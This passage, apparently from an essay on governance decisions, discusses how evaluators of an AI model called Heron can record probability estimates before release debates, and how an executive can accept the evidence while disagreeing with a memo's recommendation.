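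One safeguard is to settle on an estimate of the likelihood before anyone discusses the release. Each of Heron's evaluators could write down an estimate and the reasons for it on Monday, and someone else could work out the options and their drawbacks on Tuesday. If the head of evaluations then wants to change the 30%, the memo should show both figures and explain the change. Scoring estimates against what happens also helps, because someone who regularly adds ten percentage points to get attention will eventually have a worse record than colleagues who don't.

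The chief executive can also disagree with the memo's recommendation without disputing its evidence. An executive who thinks the delay would cost $100 million can accept the 30% but calculate a threshold of about 42%, so releasing Heron on time makes sense. A government analyst who is not allowed to make recommendations could still list the same options and costs.
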